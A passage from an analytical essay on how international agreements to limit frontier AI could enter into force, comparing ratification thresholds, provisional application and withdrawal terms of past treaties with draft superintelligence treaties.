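Voluntary promises can lead to law without a treaty. In September 2025 California enacted a law requiring the largest AI developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, much as companies had promised in Seoul. Britain, which co-hosted the Seoul summit, still has no such law. The difference had more to do with politics in California and Britain than with the pledge being non-binding.

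Later governments can easily drop informal commitments. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety on his first day back in office and declined to sign the Paris statement three weeks later. The American safety institute lasted longer, under a new name and with a different focus. It was better protected than the declarations that had encouraged its creation because it had staff and technical work that the new administration found useful.

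This makes informal agreements a reasonable choice for shared research, joint testing and first attempts at standards, where a country loses little if a partner drops out. They are much riskier for limiting the most capable models. Neither China nor the United States could safely stop a training run based only on the other's endorsement of a declaration. Each would also need to be able to monitor the other's data centres.

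## Which treaty rules shorten the wait?

Limits on the most capable AI models would probably need a treaty, which states would then have to ratify. Its drafters cannot hurry a legislature, but they can choose how many ratifications the treaty needs to take effect, whether states can apply it before then, what states lose by staying out, and how easily members can leave.

### Counting states or counting emissions

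The high seas agreement, which lets countries create protected areas in waters beyond national control, needed 60 ratifications, from any states, to take effect. It opened for signature on 20 September 2023. Palau ratified first, in January 2024, and Morocco and Sierra Leone took the total past 60 on 19 September 2025, according to IISD's *With 60 Ratifications, BBNJ Agreement to Enter into Force in January 2026* (2025). The agreement took effect 120 days later. Governments had spent nearly two decades negotiating it, according to UN Geneva's *UN ‘high seas’ treaty clears ratification threshold* (2025), much longer than the two years it took to reach 60 ratifications.

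Requiring only a set number of ratifications gives no state a veto, but it does nothing to bring in the states that matter most. When the High Seas Treaty reached its 60th ratification, the United States, China and Britain had all signed but not ratified it. The EU's ratification did not count towards the 60, according to IFAW's *Global momentum carries High Seas Treaty to historic entry into force*, because that would have counted the same countries twice.

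The Paris Agreement on climate change could take effect only after at least 55 parties, together accounting for at least 55% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, had joined. It opened for signature on 22 April 2016. The United States and China, the two largest emitters, joined on 3 September, and India on 2 October, according to Power Magazine. By 4 October, 62 parties had joined, but they accounted for only about 52% of emissions, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Paris climate agreement to take effect Nov 4* (2016). The EU, seven of its members, Canada and a few others joined the next day, bringing the total to 74 parties with 59% of emissions, according to WRI's *Paris Agreement Clears Final Hurdle*.

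The Paris Agreement entered into force on 4 November 2016, six and a half months after it opened for signature. The UN's climate chief called the speed "unprecedented in recent experience", according to UNFCCC's *Landmark Climate Change Agreement to Enter into Force* (2016).

A state can block a 55% threshold on its own only if it has more than 45% of the total. On the official list, China had about 20% of emissions, the United States 18% and Russia 7.5%, so these three could have kept the Paris Agreement from entering into force only if all of them had stayed out.

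The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 had the same thresholds of 55 countries and 55% of emissions, and it took almost seven years to enter into force. Its 55% counted only the carbon dioxide that industrialised countries had emitted in 1990. The United States accounted for 36% of those emissions and Russia for 17%. After President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in 2001, the remaining countries accounted for 64%, but only 47% without Russia, so the protocol could not take effect unless Russia ratified it. Russia did so in November 2004, after the EU had agreed terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization.

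Governments also had a political reason to ratify the Paris Agreement quickly. Donald Trump had promised to pull the United States out, but under the agreement no party could give notice of withdrawal in the first three years, and withdrawal took effect a year after notice at the earliest. The agreement took effect four days before the 2016 election, so the United States could not leave until 4 November 2020, which is the day it left.

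A treaty that requires certain states to ratify before it takes effect can also include a waiver. The Treaty of Tlatelolco of 1967, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America and the Caribbean, required ratifications from every state in the region and from several outside powers. But any state could waive those conditions for itself. Eleven had done so by April 1969, and the treaty took effect among them. Argentina joined in 1994 and Cuba in 2002. The test-ban treaty, which requires ratification by 44 named states and has no such waiver, has still not taken effect. A waiver would help less with an agreement between rivals, because neither would want to be bound without the other.

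### A threshold based on computing power

The Paris Agreement could take effect only after at least 55 parties producing at least 55% of global emissions had joined. If an AI treaty copied this rule, with computing power in place of emissions, the United States could block it alone. Since 2022, 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to *Geopolitics of AI*, a page from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry. The rest of the world, including China, has only 28%, which is below the threshold. China could not block the treaty alone, and the United States and 54 small countries could bring it into force without China.

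A state with a share *s* of computing power can block any threshold above 100% − *s*. That share depends on how the drafters measure computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of computing power at the end of 2025, when five American companies owned 71%. Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country*, an older count based on where large clusters of chips were located, gives China 15%.

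| Measure | US share | US could block a threshold above | China's share | China could block a threshold above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where chips have ended up since 2022 | 72% | 28% | 10% | 90% |
| Where large clusters were in May 2025 | About 75% | 25% | 15% | 85% |
| Who owned the chips at the end of 2025 | At least 71% | 29% or less | 5% | 95% |

On the first measure, a threshold of 91% would give the United States and China each a veto. But they have only 82% between them, so the treaty would also need states with half of the remaining 18%. A group of medium-sized countries could then hold up an agreement that both the United States and China wanted.

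Negotiators would argue over how much computing power to attribute to each country. A data centre that an American company builds in the Gulf could be counted as American because of its ownership or as foreign because of its location. China's total number of chips is also uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s into the country by the end of 2025. The Paris Agreement avoided this kind of dispute by using the emissions figures that countries had reported by the day it was adopted. An AI treaty could also include a fixed list of figures, but they would go out of date much faster.

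A simpler rule would require ratification by the United States, China and a modest number of other countries. Either of the two could then keep the treaty from taking effect, but a limit on the most capable models would achieve little if either stayed out.

### Applying a treaty before it is in force

States can also shorten the wait by applying a treaty provisionally, before it enters into force. Five have declared that they will do this with Convention 108+, the updated data protection treaty. According to the Dutch Treaty Database, Norway and Bulgaria made their declarations when they signed in October 2018, with effect from February 2019, and Lithuania, Estonia and Cyprus made theirs when they ratified in 2020. Of the five, only Norway has not ratified.

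The practical effect has been small. The treaty applies provisionally only between states that have made the declaration, so Norway's declaration covers its relations with just four countries. Those four had already ratified or soon did, and were waiting for the 38-state threshold to be met. Norway is the only one using provisional application in place of ratification, and after almost eight years it may see less need to ratify.

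Provisional application raises a constitutional objection because it lets a government put a treaty into effect before the legislature has approved it. If parliament then rejects the treaty, people and companies may already have acted on its rules. Some countries limit the practice for this reason. The Swiss government may apply a treaty provisionally only if essential Swiss interests require it and the matter is urgent. It must then send the treaty to parliament within six months. An American president can generally apply a treaty provisionally only as far as existing law and presidential powers allow, since going further would bypass the Senate.

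Provisional application can also be expensive. The Energy Charter Treaty of 1994 protects foreign investors in energy, and signatories had to apply it provisionally as far as their own constitutions and laws permitted. Russia signed it, never ratified it, and announced in 2009 that it would not become a party. In 2014, arbitrators ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos. The arbitrators rejected Russia's argument that its law did not allow such claims under an unratified treaty. The Dutch Supreme Court dismissed Russia's last challenge to the awards in October 2025.

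The AI convention has no clause on provisional application, although its signatories could agree to it separately. Provisional application would not help much with rights that people need new laws to exercise, such as challenging an automated decision. It would suit a future treaty's technical provisions better, because governments could probably exchange lists of their largest data centres, for example, under powers they already have.

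### Making it costly to stay outside

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which controls chemicals that damage the ozone layer, gave countries outside it a commercial reason to join. Its parties had to stop importing those chemicals from non-parties within a year of its entry into force. Later, they also had to stop exporting the chemicals to non-parties and importing products that contained them, such as refrigerators, from non-parties. A non-party could avoid these restrictions by showing that it already complied with the protocol.

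These restrictions get stronger as more countries join. Suppose joining costs a country $10 million in new equipment, and being shut out of all its foreign markets would cost it $20 million. If members account for 30% of its trade, staying out costs $6 million and it stays out. If they account for 60%, staying out costs $12 million and it joins, which makes staying out more expensive for the next country. The protocol could not take effect until 11 states with at least two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so members had to make up a large part of the market before the restrictions could begin. It took effect on 1 January 1989, the earliest date its text allowed and less than 16 months after it opened for signature.

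Every country in the UN eventually joined the Montreal Protocol, but it is hard to say how much of that was due to its trade rules, because other factors also favored joining. Developing countries had ten extra years to comply, and China and India joined only after richer countries had agreed in 1990 to help pay for phasing out ozone-depleting chemicals. Chemical companies also expected to sell substitutes.

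*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, applies the same idea to superintelligence. Parties would normally approve AI chip sales to one another and refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to non-parties. Most countries would find it very hard to do without those imports. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

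This gives China a positive reason to ratify, because the United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips and the treaty would restore it under monitoring, though Congress might not like that. The incentive would be weaker if smuggling continued, since smuggled chips make up about a third of China's computing power by Epoch AI's middle estimate. It would also do little to persuade the United States, where the leading chip designers are based.

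The draft treaty goes much further than the Montreal Protocol by authorising cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military action against any state trying to build superintelligence, including non-parties. A treaty cannot bind a state that has not agreed to it, so the draft relies on the right of self-defence, but many governments would dispute that use of the right. Some governments might join out of fear, while others might refuse to ratify a text that commits them to tolerating such attacks.

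### Entering and leaving the draft AI treaties

The published drafts cover limits on AI in much more detail than how the treaty would take effect. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published its draft as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes all 15 articles, none of which covers entry into force. The book's version gives parties 120 days from entry into force to register their large chip clusters and move them to declared sites, but does not specify what triggers entry into force.

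By default, such a treaty would need the consent of every state that negotiated it. This rule may suit MIRI's draft, which starts as an agreement between the United States and China and lets other countries join later. The book's version has a conference of all parties and a 15-seat executive council, so dozens of states might help negotiate it. The default rule would work badly there because each of those states would have a veto.

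A long wait would be especially harmful because both drafts treat old and new models differently. They ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations and limit further training of models that already exist at entry into force to 10²³. Neither limit would undo a much larger run that a company finished before that date, so signatories would have a reason to complete their biggest models while ratification was pending. The interim obligation might forbid building superintelligence, which would plainly defeat the treaty's purpose, but whether it would forbid a somewhat larger model is less clear. Drafters could reduce the problem by using the date of signature as the cut-off.

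MIRI proposes steps that the United States and China could take before agreeing to binding limits. They would start with a joint declaration, track their own chips and research verification methods, then test those methods together. Little of this would need ratification, so it could achieve some of what provisional application would, without the constitutional difficulty.

The drafts are more specific about leaving:

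| Agreement | Notice required | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 90 days | Extraordinary events must threaten the country's supreme interests |
| Finke's proposal for an AI agreement | 4 months | Extraordinary circumstances |
| Outer Space Treaty | 1 year | Not in the treaty's first year |
| Paris Agreement | 1 year | Not in the first three years |
| MIRI's and the book's drafts | 12 months | Extraordinary events; the state must give up or disable its large AI chip clusters |

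*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) proposes that members be able to leave within four months. It assumes that NATO's members and China have signed a cap on training. Members might need to leave if a country outside the agreement got enough chips to catch up and started building a data centre. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so members would need to be able to leave in that time. This is fairly short by past standards, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements.

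The 12 months in the other drafts address the opposite danger, that the departing state is the one planning to race, by giving the other parties time to make sure it can't. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the rule on giving up chips goes beyond what they readily found in earlier treaties.

An easier exit should make a treaty easier to ratify, because doubtful senators know the country can withdraw later, but it also makes the treaty less valuable to the other parties. The rule requiring a country to surrender its AI chips if it leaves is so severe that it could easily prevent ratification. Most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, and two-thirds of the Senate seems unlikely to accept that condition.

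States might accept a treaty more easily if it has a time limit. Finke recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for developing AI safely. The Non-Proliferation Treaty started with a 25-year term, and its parties extended it indefinitely in 1995. But AI companies that expect the limits to expire could spend the last few years of the term preparing for a burst of training.

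### Does speed cost depth?

Treaties that require less of states are usually easier to ratify. Under the Paris Agreement, each country sets its own emissions target and faces no penalty for missing it, which helped President Barack Obama join without a Senate vote. The Kyoto Protocol had binding targets, and the United States never ratified it. Paris was ratified so quickly partly because it was shallow, in Downs and colleagues' sense that it changed little about what states would have done anyway.

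But shallow treaties, which require little of their members, can also be slow to ratify, as the AI convention shows. In *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, Hoxtell (2025) expects the convention's exemptions, including one for most private sector activities, to limit its effectiveness. Shallow treaties provoke less opposition, but they also give supporters less reason to spend time on them. The Paris Agreement avoided this problem because world leaders and campaigners backed it and an election created a deadline.

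The Montreal Protocol took effect quickly and eventually led to deep cuts. It first required rich countries to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by 1998. Its parties can agree to tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers, by a two-thirds vote if they cannot reach consensus, and the change binds all of them without new ratification. By 1992 they had replaced the 50% cut with an almost complete phase-out by 1996. Adding new chemicals still takes an amendment that each state must ratify, and the United States took six years to ratify the one adopted in 2016.

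A similar rule would be valuable for AI, because any limit on computing power will need frequent revision. Both drafts would let a technical body change the training thresholds, subject to control by an executive council, and would let the body's head make emergency changes for up to 30 days. These changes would not need ratification, unlike the change to START II's deadline.

Legislatures may object that they are approving limits nobody has set yet. A US federal appeals court showed some sympathy for this concern in 2006, when it held that later decisions about exemptions by the Montreal Protocol's parties were not enforceable as American law. MIRI's version partly answers the objection, because the United States would have a veto on the council and nobody could permanently tighten the limits against its will. The book's version would let a majority of the 15 members do so, which would make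 it much harder to get through the Senate.
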